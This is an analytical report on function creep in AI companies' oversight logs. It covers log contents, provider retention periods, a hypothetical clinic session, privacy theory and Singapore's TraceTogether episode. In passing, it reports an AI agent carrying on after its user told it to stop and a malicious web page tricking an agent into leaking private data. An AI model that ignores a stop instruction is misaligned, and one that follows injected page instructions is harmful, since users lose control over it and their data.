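# Function Creep in AI Oversight Logs and Its Effect on Trust in Monitoring

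## What AI oversight logs record and what counts as function creep

An AI oversight log is a company's record of what people ask an AI system to do and what the system does in response, kept so that staff or software can check it for harm. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all keep such logs in some form and use them to find customers who break the rules and to work out why a model went wrong. Function creep is a gradual and easily missed change in a data system's purpose. Scholars of surveillance and technology law were using the term before ChatGPT appeared.

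In AI, the concern is that conversations a company stores to catch fraud could turn up years later in a divorce case or an advertising profile. People who expect this may refuse all monitoring, including the monitoring that protected them. Whether oversight logs are reused in this way and whether people react as feared are empirical questions, and the answers to both depend on what the logs contain.

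### What a log contains

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partners, defines a log as any record that the use of an AI system generates. A chatbot's log includes the user's prompt, any standing instructions from the company or developer, the model's output, and details such as the time and length of the exchange. An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing its own steps and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It generates far more log data, which can also include each tool call (the instruction that the model sends to another program), the program's response, and the model's written reasoning.

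Oversight logs contain more than the conversation. They also include account data. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers device identifiers, general location and subscription details, among other things. Companies also run classifiers, which are software that sorts text into categories of harm, and record the scores. When an employee checks a flagged exchange, the log also includes the employee's decision or note.

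Security researchers tend to want thorough agent logs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends recording events such as permission checks, every use of a tool or credential, changes to the agent's memory, and network requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the instruction each action served, the chain of authority behind it, and the rule or risk score that allowed it. Both papers also call for restraint, because logs this complete may hold sensitive data. *Authorization Architectures* treats how to balance completeness against this risk as an open question for logs that several organisations must be able to piece together.

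*Soei* (2026), a paper on recording the work of coding agents, examines raw logs from five months of one developer's agent activity. Strings that looked like passwords or access keys appeared in 1,326 records across 16 of 45 sessions. Only 44 of those records were prompts written by a human. The rest were the agent's own messages and the commands it passed to tools, because the agent kept repeating secrets it had come across. One developer is a tiny sample, and only 208 of the matches were high-confidence. Still, even people who are careful about what they type have limited control over what an agent's log records. Ansari (2026) argues more broadly in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring a model's training, and that the law on query monitoring lags behind the technology.

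### Why companies keep records of use

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that it is no longer enough for a safety system to judge each request and then discard the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, none of which need look alarming alone. Software has to compare activity over time to detect the pattern, which requires keeping some record of that activity. Detecting stolen logins also requires a record, because they show up as a break from an account's normal behaviour. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) extends the argument to faults in the model itself, such as an agent carrying on after its user has told it to stop, which may become apparent only over a long task. OpenAI adds that wider context helps to tell legitimate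 work from misuse, so a longer record can also clear people of suspicion.

The two companies have a stake in this argument, but their interests don't all favor retention. Many of the business customers they were addressing wanted less of it, and a company has little to gain from inventing a reason to disappoint them. Neither announcement includes a figure for how much misuse would go undetected if requests were checked one at a time. The argument also shows only that someone must hold the data for a while, and both companies are now building systems that let the customer hold it.

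A second use of logs is to investigate incidents after they happen. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) examine why agents cause harm, for instance when a malicious web page tricks one into sending private data to a stranger. Existing incident databases rely on voluntary and mostly public reports, which seldom include the agent's reasoning or browsing history. Ezell et al. therefore recommend that developers and deployers retain activity logs and make them available to investigators on request. This would help explain accidents, but it would also give a new group of people access to the logs.

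### One session, from request to deletion

In a hypothetical case, the manager of a small dental clinic needs appointment records from an old backup, but the receptionist who knew the password has quit. The stages of review in this example follow Microsoft's description of abuse monitoring for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service.

On Monday morning the manager asks an AI agent to open the backup. The clinic's software reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and the provider's servers record the request, the account and the time. The agent searches the clinic's shared drive, finds the password in an old handover note and opens the backup. The log records each step and the data it returns. By ten o'clock it contains patients' names, a working password and a remark about why the receptionist left, none of which the manager typed.

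A classifier flags the exchange as possible unauthorised access of medium severity. Often the process would stop there. But the manager had made two attempts in blunter language the week before, and the monitoring software raises the score based on how often an account triggers the classifier and whether the repetition looks deliberate. A second model checks the classification but cannot reach the required confidence, because opening a locked file may be wrong or harmless depending on who owns it.

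So the case goes to an employee. At Microsoft, that person works from a secured computer and needs a team manager's approval to see the text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that, for the data it retains from its strongest models, the company records every such access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. The reviewer decides that the clinic owns the file, writes a two-line note and closes the case. If the reviewer had confirmed abuse, the clinic would have received an email and, unless the abuse was severe or recurring, probably a chance to explain.

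Finally, the provider deletes the file, but not all at once. Without a flag, a provider with a 30-day rule would erase the session within a month. If the session is flagged, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows the company to keep the prompts and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. These longer periods apply to the automated flag, and Anthropic gives no shorter one for a flag that a reviewer later dismisses. A provider on these terms could therefore keep a score that marks the clinic as a possible intruder for up to five years after deleting the text that produced it. During that time, nobody could see that the classifier had been wrong unless the reviewer's note survived or the clinic had kept its own copy of the text.

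Plenty of people might want the file in the meantime:

- The clinic's owner might want to know how the manager spends the morning. Microsoft already gives an employer's administrators tools to search what staff have asked its workplace Copilot.
- The receptionist's lawyer might want the remark about the departure, and the police might want the whole session if a patient complains. In its dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI has had to explain to users how a court order affects their data.
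- Engineers might want examples for training, and an advertising team might want the customer's interests. In its consumer Copilot, Microsoft uses conversation history to personalise advertisements where a user's settings allow it.
- Outside researchers might want to study misuse. Microsoft says that it works with external organisations that review Copilot conversations for safety purposes.

### Safety-only records and product records

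Most of these claimants would not care why the company had the file, but anyone judging safety monitoring has to consider the reason, because a company would hold some of this material even without monitoring.

A saved ChatGPT conversation is a product record, meaning one that exists because the service needs it. It stays in the account until the user deletes it or a workplace policy removes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A safety-only record is one that the company would have deleted, or never made, if safety monitoring did not require it. ChatGPT's temporary chats are an example. They do not appear in the user's history and OpenAI does not train on them, but OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days "for safety purposes". OpenAI makes nearly the same distinction for its API, where it separates "abuse monitoring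 logs" from "application state".

Google's Gemini app has logs that fall between the two. When a user turns off the Keep Activity setting, chats no longer appear in the saved history, but Google still stores them for 72 hours, partly to answer the user and partly to protect itself, its users and the public. It uses only the last 24 hours of chat as context for a reply, so the first day of storage looks mostly like a product record and the next two look more like a safety record, although Google also mentions handling feedback and recovering from system failures.

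A product record can also become a safety-only record, for example when a user deletes a chat that a classifier has flagged and the company keeps its copy because of the flag.

When a court obtains someone's ordinary chat history, this is evidence that AI companies hold revealing data, but not that safety monitoring created the exposure, since the history would have existed anyway. Users may not distinguish chat histories from oversight logs. Few could say which kind of record a company holds about them, and distrust of one may well spread to the other.

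### How long the records last

Retention periods differ between products as much as between companies. For the Claude apps that individuals use, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same two-year and seven-year limits as the business terms. Google's *Additional usage policies* set a 55-day period for the Gemini API. For the models it hosts on Azure, Microsoft describes a store of flagged samples for human review but gives no retention period. The periods below come from versions of the providers' own pages dated between November 2025 and November 2026.

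| Service | Ordinary period | Flagged or reviewed material |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer Claude | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons; no figure |
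| OpenAI, API | Abuse monitoring logs up to 30 days | Longer if the law or protection from harm requires it; no figure |
| Google, Gemini app | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Human-reviewed chats up to 3 years |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | No separate figure |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | 18 months by default | No separate figure |
| Microsoft, Azure-hosted models | Automated review stores no text | Samples stored for human review; no figure |

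Anthropic may keep chats beyond its stated retention period when the law requires it or when it needs them to combat violations of its rules, and OpenAI and Google make similar exceptions. If a user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may keep them, with identifying details removed, for up to five years.

Some business customers can avoid most of this through zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. There are exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it is legally required to report. Some API features that depend on storage, such as stored conversations, also keep data under ZDR. OpenAI's exclusion applies to "customer content", and the company lists classifier outputs separately as metadata, so it may keep a classifier score even when it does not keep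 the prompt. Customers need approval for ZDR, and providers can withhold it. For example, Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's strongest models.

OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring, a weaker alternative to ZDR, removes customer content in nearly all cases from the abuse logs, which are kept only for safety. It leaves content in the storage that product features need, whereas ZDR is meant to remove it from both.

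### What counts as function creep

Hundreds of publications use the term "function creep" each year, but it went a long time without a definition. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". "Proper activity" is what the system is for. "Transformative" means that the change is one of kind, which distinguishes function creep from innovation, according to the longer abstract on The Living Library, a research digest. "Imperceptibly" means that people miss the change as it happens, because each step looks like a small extension of the last. The change is "contestable" because it calls for a debate that people usually have not had.

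Function creep could happen to the clinic's classifier score, which engineers built to decide which sessions a reviewer should read. Suppose the support desk starts sorting complaints by the score, since high scores tend to come with angry callers. The sales team then asks to see it before renewing contracts. A year later the provider offers employers a list of scores by staff member, as a security feature, and the clinic's owner looks up the manager's score before an appraisal. No single step was large and nobody announced a new purpose, but employers can now use a score built for finding misuse to grade their employees.

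A data breach is not function creep, because the system's purpose has not changed, even though a thief who copies the log could harm the patients more than anything the sales team did. An openly announced change of terms also falls outside the definition. A provider that writes to every customer in March to say that flagged sessions will train its models from June may be acting badly, and customers may object or leave, but they can see what they are objecting to. Openness is a matter of degree, though, and a notice in paragraph forty of a policy that nobody reads barely counts as an announcement.

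The company foresaw other uses from the start, such as suspending an account after a reviewer confirms fraud. These uses are hard to mark off because the drafters of privacy terms anticipate so many. Anthropic's terms provide for keeping chats as the law requires and, for consumer accounts, also to resolve disputes. Preserving a session for a court case is therefore a foreseen use under the terms, though the clinic manager may not have foreseen it. Koops's definition depends on what the system is properly for, so a catch-all clause probably does not determine whether a use is function creep, though it may for some legal purposes.

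Secondary use is a broader and more neutral term than function creep. It covers any use of data beyond the purpose of collection, objectionable or not. Much of it is harmless. For example, Dubois and colleagues looked for cases where models had refused to do the work in logs from tests of their performance on cybersecurity tasks, because refusals would have made the scores misleading. This was a second use of the logs, but it seems unobjectionable.

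Calling a change function creep requires knowing the system's original purpose, and companies differ in how narrowly they define it. Google says it uses abuse-monitoring data from the Gemini API solely to enforce its policies and never to train models, so any other use would be a clear departure. For the Gemini app, its stated purposes include providing, improving and personalising services, developing new ones, measuring performance and protecting the public, so almost any later use of those chats would fall under one of them.

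Kornweitz, in an essay for the AI Now Institute, doubts that a fixed starting point exists. The essay argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, and that writers are wrong to treat function creep as an exception. This is in tension with "imperceptibly", since a change that everyone should expect is not very surprising. But the two positions are partly compatible, because a provider can know that stored data tends to be put to new uses and still fail to notice when this starts happening to its own classifier scores.

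## Theory: why stored records attract new uses and when a new use is wrong

Stored records attract new uses partly because someone has already paid to collect them. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, illustrates this with an imaginary vote on a city's proposal to install street cameras and wipe the tapes every 24 hours. 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras but no archive or face recognition, and 60% would gladly accept all three. In each of the two groups that favor cameras, 30% think the system costs too much.

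If the city proposed cameras, stored tapes and face recognition together at the start, only 42% would vote for them. A proposal for cameras alone passes with 56%. A few years later, once the cameras are installed, someone suggests keeping the tapes and adding face recognition at no extra cost. With the objection about money gone, 60% vote yes, although nobody has changed their mind about privacy. By voting for the first proposal, the people who wanted only cameras helped bring about the result they liked least.

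### Why the uses of a record drift

At an AI company, the software that captures prompts and tool calls, the classifiers and the review staff are the equivalent of the cameras. Deleting text after 30 days, like wiping the tapes, protects past conversations but leaves the system in place, so a company that later wanted to keep everything for five years would have little to build. Volokh adds that running a small system teaches the operator how to run a larger one, and that information can lower legal obstacles as well as financial ones. For example, a register of gun owners might give police grounds to search homes they could not otherwise enter. Similarly, a classifier score might give an investigator a reason to request the conversation behind it.

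Stored records also attract new uses because the same methods of analysis suit very different purposes. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who says that the tools that find fraud, or customers about to change phone provider, can also look for terrorists. Andrejevic calls function creep "all but irresistible" in these conditions. That is too strong, since lawyers, regulators and the risk of losing customers can hold companies back. But conversations are unusually easy to repurpose, because an employer can learn far more about an employee from what they asked a chatbot than from which doors they opened.

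Koops relates function creep to several older ideas, including ratchet effects, in which a policy is easier to extend than to reverse. Another is reverse adaptation, the political theorist Langdon Winner's term for people adjusting their aims to suit the technology they have, as Mars Hill Audio explains in introducing Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977). In the dental clinic example, the provider had no plan to help employers grade their staff until a score existed and someone thought of using it that way.

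A crisis can make people accept a use they had rejected for years. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Naarttijärvi, 2022) traces this in Swedish surveillance law. A 1973 act allowed the authorities, with a court order, to tap the phones of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not safely send home. It usually applied to no more than three people a year. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the act to citizens and concluded that further exceptions were "out of the question". Another inquiry reached a similar view the following year.

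In 2007, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the bombings in Madrid and London, Sweden gave its Security Service wider powers of preventive surveillance. The government argued that these powers were nothing new, citing the rules for foreigners awaiting deportation. The old limit had survived the assassination of a prime minister, so a crisis does not always remove a safeguard. But legislators had accepted the deportation rules only because they covered so few people, and those rules later served as a precedent for a much larger exception.

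Naarttijärvi distinguishes function creep from "safeguard rollbacks", in which the purpose stays much the same while the protections weaken. In 2008 Sweden allowed its signals intelligence agency to collect data from fibre-optic cables. After a public backlash, the government barred the police and the Security Service from directing the collection. In 2013 both gained that power, on condition that they received no intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 the government dropped the condition because it could have forced the agency to stop reporting on a planned attack as soon as the police opened a case. It was replaced by a narrower rule that stops the police from using the intelligence in criminal investigations. The argument for removing the condition was sensible, but by then the agencies the government had first excluded were helping to choose what to collect.

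The same could happen at an AI company that adopts no new purpose for its logs. It might let reviewers read flagged text without a manager's approval because approvals were slow, then give contractors access because the reviewers were overworked. If another company bought it, the people who had promised restraint might all be gone. The logs would still be used to detect misuse, so a definition of function creep based on a system's purpose could miss these changes.

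Technology can also change what a record reveals while the rules stay the same. Swedish legislators kept repeating, almost word for word, that data about phone calls were much less sensitive than the calls themselves, even as those data grew from a list of numbers dialled from a landline in the 1960s to include a mobile phone's minute-by-minute location. Naarttijärvi calls this a change in affordances, meaning what a technology lets people do. The same can happen with AI logs. A language model can now search an archive that a team of employees would once have needed months to read, so a privacy assessment made in the year the logs were collected may greatly understate what they now reveal.

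Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, argue that people also get used to observation. A "nick" is an intrusion with little immediate risk, which the law tends not to address. Apple's FaceID, for example, keeps an encrypted face scan on the user's phone, which is good design, but it also gets people used to having a device scan their face every day. Hartzog and colleagues contrast the outcry over Google's camera glasses around 2013 with the warmer reception for later models. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the later glasses may have been better products. Their legal argument is stronger. If courts protect only the privacy that people reasonably expect, and people expect less each year, the protection shrinks even if no one votes to reduce it.

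In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz regards drift in use as normal for algorithmic systems and criticises a proposal for police software that would pause for a human decision whenever a new use might conflict with the original purpose. Kornweitz argues that the pause could hurt someone who needs the system to issue a document, and that the belief that designers can control use is what enables function creep. In *If we're serious about technology we need to stop creeping around* (2017), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom describes a related practice, "inverted function creep", in which a company collects as much data as it can under the broadest possible terms so that it never has to change the purpose.

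Kornweitz's argument rests on a few examples. Showing that reuse is the norm would also require counting the systems that kept to their original purpose. Still, the argument gives a reason to shift the burden of proof to companies. If a company says it will use its logs only for safety, it should be able to explain what would prevent other uses.

### How exposure grows with time

None of these mechanisms comes with a rate. The numbers below are invented, to show how much the retention period could matter.

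Suppose new demands on a record arise at random, at an average of 0.2 a year, or one every five years. The chance that none arises in T years is e^(−0.2T), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one demand while the company holds the record is therefore:

**1 − e^(−0.2T)**

If only half of all demands succeed, the rate of successful demands falls to 0.1 a year.

| Time held | Chance of at least one demand | Chance of at least one success, if half succeed |
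|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 2 years | 33% | 18% |
| 7 years | 75% | 50% |

The two longer periods match Anthropic's limits for flagged text and classifier scores. In this model, the score is most likely to attract a new demand, although it contains far less than the conversation.

The formula assumes T is fixed, but a court can order a company to suspend deletion. If an order kept a 30-day record for one more year, the chance of a further demand would rise from 1.6% to about 19%. The order is itself a new demand, and it is likely to come when other people want the data too.

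A constant rate is also unrealistic. If a crisis tripled the rate for one of the two years, the two-year risk would be 55% instead of 33%. A large archive probably attracts more requests than a small one, so shorter retention would probably help more than the formula implies. Users' risks are also linked, because one order can cover millions of conversations. A 33% risk for each user could therefore mean a 33% chance that all users are exposed together. Deletion also doesn't help once someone outside the company has a copy.

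### Why one reuse can end acceptance

Whether people put up with this risk depends on what they get in return. As a simple rule, a user accepts monitoring if:

**b > c + p × h**

Here b is the benefit of accepting, such as protection from fraud or access to the service, and c is the direct cost, such as the discomfort of knowing a stranger may read a conversation. The user believes harmful reuse has probability p and would do harm h. With b = 5, c = 1 and h = 40, the two sides are equal at p = 0.10, and the user refuses above that. If the user expected demands at the rate in the last example, and expected every one to succeed and do this much harm, the user would refuse once the company kept records for a little over six months.

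Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that the provider is careful and a 10% chance that it is careless. A careful provider would reuse any given record harmfully with a probability of 2%, and a careless one with a probability of 32%. The overall probability of harmful reuse, p, is then 0.05, the total cost is 3, and the user accepts. Later the user learns that the provider has reused a colleague's record in this way. A careless provider is 16 times as likely as a careful one to have done this, so the chance that the provider is careless rises from 10% to 64%. That raises p to about 0.21 and the total cost to 9.5, nearly twice the benefit.

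A news story about a stranger should usually count for less than a colleague's experience. Even a careful provider with millions of users will eventually produce such a story, so one story does little to distinguish careful providers from careless ones. But users rarely know how many records a provider has left alone, and they may react as strongly as if the story were about a colleague. A strong reaction is justified if the story reveals a policy rather than a lapse.

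Fear can spread even when no data is reused. Kornweitz describes what happened when the World Food Programme, which stores biometric data about food aid recipients, announced a partnership with the data company Palantir to improve its logistics. According to the programme, Palantir had no access to personal data. Red Crescent workers in Syria still feared retribution from the Assad government, because Palantir's ties to American intelligence suggested that the workers might be supplying American intelligence with information. In the terms above, the choice of partner raised p.

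The first users to leave may not be the ones the monitoring is meant to catch. A user stops accepting monitoring when p reaches (b − c)/h, so people with more to lose leave at a lower p. With b and c fixed, a psychotherapist with h = 100 stops accepting at p = 0.04, while someone who asks only for recipes, with h = 4, never stops. A careful fraudster on a stolen account has little to fear from reuse, because the record is in somebody else's name, and already has ways around the monitoring. A rise in p from 0.02 to 0.05 could therefore drive away the therapist and keep the fraudster. Fraudsters who use their own names have more to lose and might also leave, so the effect on detection depends on how many hide their identity.

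The condition describes what people will tolerate, which is a poor guide to what they should tolerate. An employee who will lose their job unless they use a monitored assistant has a very large b and will accept almost anything.

### What makes a new use legitimate

Monitoring is legitimate if the people it covers have good reason to accept it. Most privacy terms rely on consent to provide that reason. But *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) points out that consent to one purpose would be worthless if a company could then choose any other. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) finds a deeper fault in relying on consent, which is that it assumes people can understand everything relevant to their choice when they agree. Clearer policies will not fix that. AI logs can also include information about people who never agreed to anything.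 In the clinic example, the manager accepted the provider's terms, but the log also contained patients' names and a remark about the receptionist.

Nissenbaum's alternative, contextual integrity, also covers these people. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor who may tell another doctor a patient's symptoms to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name. The lecture slides *contextual integrity* break each flow of information into five parts: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. As a first approximation, a flow is acceptable if all five fit established norms.

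If a reviewer reads the remark about why the receptionist left, in confidence and only to decide whether the clinic has broken into someone else's files, the flow fits what people might expect of a safety check. If the provider passes the same remark to the receptionist's next employer, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow breaks the norm even though the provider already held the remark and the manager had agreed to the terms. *the danger of contextual integrity* describes the theory as perhaps the dominant one among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. Part of its appeal is that it explains why people keep an interest in information they have already shared.

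The test works less well where norms are new or unstable. People use one chatbot as a search engine, a colleague and a confidant, and each role would suggest different rules for the log. If Hartzog and colleagues are right about habituation, norms will also loosen as surveillance spreads, and a flow of information that was wrong in 2024 could pass the test in 2034 because people had stopped objecting.

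Raw data present a further difficulty. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, observes that bare GPS coordinates can escape the norms because they seem to have no meaning. A classifier score of 0.7 seems equally meaningless until someone relabels it as an employee's risk rating, and that label may be wrong. *Criminal Data Function Creep*, a study of background checks based on interviews and the records of 104 New Jersey residents, found incorrect and misleading data in files that people now use to screen others. An error that would only delay a safety reviewer by five minutes could keep an applicant from getting a job.

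Public authorisation can also give people some grounds to accept a new use they never consented to, if a legislature openly debates it and an independent court checks each request. It matters who does the checking. When Sweden gave its police access to past phone data in 2012, it let law enforcement agencies approve their own requests, partly on the theory that courts were less suited to weighing the "citizen perspective" in intelligence work. A ruling by the EU's top court led Sweden to move the decision to prosecutors in 2019, but Naarttijärvi is unsure whether prosecutors are independent enough either.

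Authorisation can also widen. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which considers how the authorities in China might trace an AI agent to its owner, warns that requiring legal process helps only while the list of acceptable legal instruments stays short. If the law expands, the tracing expands with it, and no technical protocol can prevent that.

These grounds can conflict. A user may have clicked through terms that allow advertising based on conversations about illness, and a court may order disclosure that no user agreed to. Since oversight logs contain information about so many people who never saw the terms, consent can't determine whether a new use of them is acceptable. A new use needs either to fit the setting in which people spoke or to be approved through an open and independent decision.

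### New uses that people should want

Some new uses easily meet that standard. Kornweitz cites Obermeyer and colleagues' study of an algorithm that scored patients' health risks. The algorithm used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, the algorithm rated them healthier than equally sick white patients, even though it did not use race as a variable. Nobody had built the system to answer the researchers' question, but they repurposed it and uncovered a serious injustice.

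*A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, a log of interactions between people and medical AI that could show when a model performs worse after retraining or treats some groups of patients unfairly. Using MedLog for these purposes would not be function creep, because it is designed for them. But strict deletion of other logs could destroy evidence of similar problems. If a hospital that kept logs only to catch misuse found in them that a model had begun to confuse two units of dosage, it would be absurd to ignore the finding because the logs were kept for another purpose.

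The acceptance condition leaves room for such uses. Suppose the user with p = 0.05 learns that researchers will certainly study the logs, with a harm of 0.5 to the user. The user's total expected harm rises from 3 to 3.5, still below 5. A certain but nearly harmless use adds less expected harm than a small chance of a harmful one. This works only if the user can tell the two kinds of use apart, and a vague notice about "additional purposes" may make the user more afraid of every other use.

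Saving lives can't justify a new use by itself, because it was also the argument for Sweden's wider surveillance powers. It also matters whether the new use investigates the system or a person. Researchers looking for a dosage error can usually work without names, but an investigator looking for a suspect needs them. The investigator's search may also save lives, but it harms an innocent person if the suspicion is wrong. Someone who could be wrongly suspected therefore has a much stronger claim to an independent check before anyone opens the file.

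### Whether "creep" is a slippery-slope argument

Objecting to a small, useful change because of what might follow is a slippery-slope argument, and such arguments have a poor reputation. Humanist Perspectives' *The Famous, or Infamous, Slippery Slope* complains that they usually assume, without evidence, that people will ignore the difference between an acceptable step and a bad one. By this reasoning, if a company can tell a dosage study from a staff appraisal today, there is no reason to expect it to lose that ability later.

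A slippery slope doesn't require anyone to forget the difference between one step and the next. In Volokh's camera vote, everyone sees the difference between wiping the tapes and archiving them, and the majority prefers to archive them. The people who take the first step are often not the people who decide on the next. A slippery slope argument also doesn't have to predict disaster with certainty. In *Slippery Slope Arguments*, the philosopher Anneli Jefferson identifies the most common version as an empirical prediction, and *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* treats the first step as making the next more likely but not inevitable.

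Hartzog and colleagues, who defend slippery-slope reasoning about privacy, accept that many such arguments are fallacious. They ask anyone who makes one to name the mechanism and explain why nothing will stop it in time. Their article doesn't always meet this standard. They describe Amazon's checkout-free shopping as "inevitably desensitizing" an entire population, shortly before conceding that people can prevent such outcomes.

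Volokh also shows when installing cameras should not lead to archiving their footage. Suppose 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want cameras without an archive and 30% want both, and that each camp prefers the middle option to the opposite extreme. The moderates can vote with one side to install the cameras and with the other to block the archive. For the cameras to lead to an archive, some people must oppose buying them but want full use of them once they are paid for. It is easy to imagine managers at an AI company thinking this way about oversight logs, but they would also have to consider customers who might leave. The argument is therefore plausible for oversight logs but needs evidence about what companies and governments have done.

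Volokh points out that fear of a slippery slope may lead people to reject a first step that most of them consider good. A constitutional right that rules out the later step they fear can free them to support the first one. Similarly, a binding limit on reuse of an oversight log might persuade people to accept monitoring they would otherwise refuse. A promise that the provider can withdraw by editing its terms gives them much less reason to accept it.

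## Case histories: monitoring systems whose purposes spread and some whose limits held

In June 2020, Singapore's government promised to use the data from its COVID-19 tracing app only for contact tracing. Seven months later, it told Parliament that the police could also obtain the data.

### TraceTogether and the police

TraceTogether was a phone app, and later also a small token, that used Bluetooth to record which other users were nearby. The device encrypted these records, kept them for 25 days, and passed them to the health ministry only if its owner caught the virus. "This data is only used for contact tracing," the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, told Parliament in *TraceTogether Programme* (2020). By then people had voluntarily downloaded the app 1.5 million times.

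Balakrishnan's promise was wrong when he made it, because section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order anyone to hand over data for a criminal investigation, and nobody had exempted TraceTogether. According to Mothership (2021), a Singapore news site, he later said that a member of the public had asked him in late October 2020 if he was certain that the data would never be used in a murder case. He had his staff check, and they told him that the code applied and that the police had already asked for the data once.

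The cabinet then debated whether to create an exemption, and in early December a member of Parliament filed a question on the subject. On 23 December, with the public still uninformed, the government announced that uptake had passed 70% and said it was "greatly encouraged by Singaporeans' trust", according to the digital ministry (MDDI) release *TraceTogether Adoption Surpasses 70%* (2020). Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, answered the question on 4 January 2021, confirming in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations.

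"Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," Balakrishnan said the next day in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021). Within the week the government had acknowledged its error and promised a law, as MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions* (2021) records. Parliament took up the bill in February under an urgent procedure. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) lists the seven kinds of crime for which the police could still use the data:

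- offences with firearms, explosives, corrosive substances or dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- killing, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody, where the fugitive threatens imminent harm
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault.

An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both.

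The new law left the police with less access than they had before the scandal, but more than the minister had promised. The system's activity had not changed much, because the police power existed from the start, but people had now learned of it. TraceTogether is therefore an odd example of function creep in Koops's sense, and it better illustrates the problem of a minister making a promise without the power to keep it.

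The opposition Workers' Party (2021) argued that the government could have avoided the furore by being clear from the start. Balakrishnan similarly said that Parliament would not have been having the debate if he had added "subject to prevailing legislation" in June. He was probably right about the debate, but it is hard to believe that those four words would have made many users think of a murder inquiry.

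The police seem to have used the data very little. In Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question* (2021), the home affairs minister said they had not accessed any contact-tracing data for investigations between February and August 2021. The government deleted the data by 1 February 2024, except for data from a May 2020 murder case. The police will keep that data indefinitely, although it was designed to last 25 days, because someone may challenge the conviction or sentence years from now, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The killing took place before the minister gave his assurance.

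### What the uptake figures measure

Anyone who expected Singaporeans to abandon TraceTogether would have been surprised by the official figures.

| Date | Participation |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2020 | Over 70% of residents |
| 5 January 2021 | 78% |
| 1 February 2021 | Over 80% |
| 30 April 2021 | About 92% of people over six |

In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while 390,000 joined the programme. By the end of April, 1,155 of 4.9 million users had asked to leave, Balakrishnan reported in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021). His successor, Teo, reported about 5,900 requests from January 2021 to April 2022 in *Data on number of requests to de-register from TraceTogether programme* (2022).

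These figures are poor evidence that people didn't mind. Months before the disclosure, the government had announced that people would need the app or token to enter workplaces, schools, shopping malls and restaurants (MDDI, *Enable Further Safer Reopening*). It postponed the full requirement, then brought it forward to 17 May 2021 (MDDI, *TraceTogether-Only SafeEntry*, 2021). A person who left the programme in January knew they would soon have trouble getting in to work.

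People could also register without using the system. A token works only if its owner carries it, and members of Parliament asked about people who might install the app and then disable it. RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset* (2021) summarises a story in the newspaper TODAY about users who said they would use the app or token less, but nobody seems to have counted such users.

For *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* (2022), Huang, Tay and colleagues interviewed 4,097 patients and visitors at a large public hospital between July 2020 and February 2021 and used software to score the words in their answers as positive or negative. The average score for people's concerns was lowest in January 2021, when the press was reporting on police access, but uptake of the tools in the same sample kept rising. In January and February, about one in six of the phrases people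 used about data security referred to the Criminal Procedure Code.

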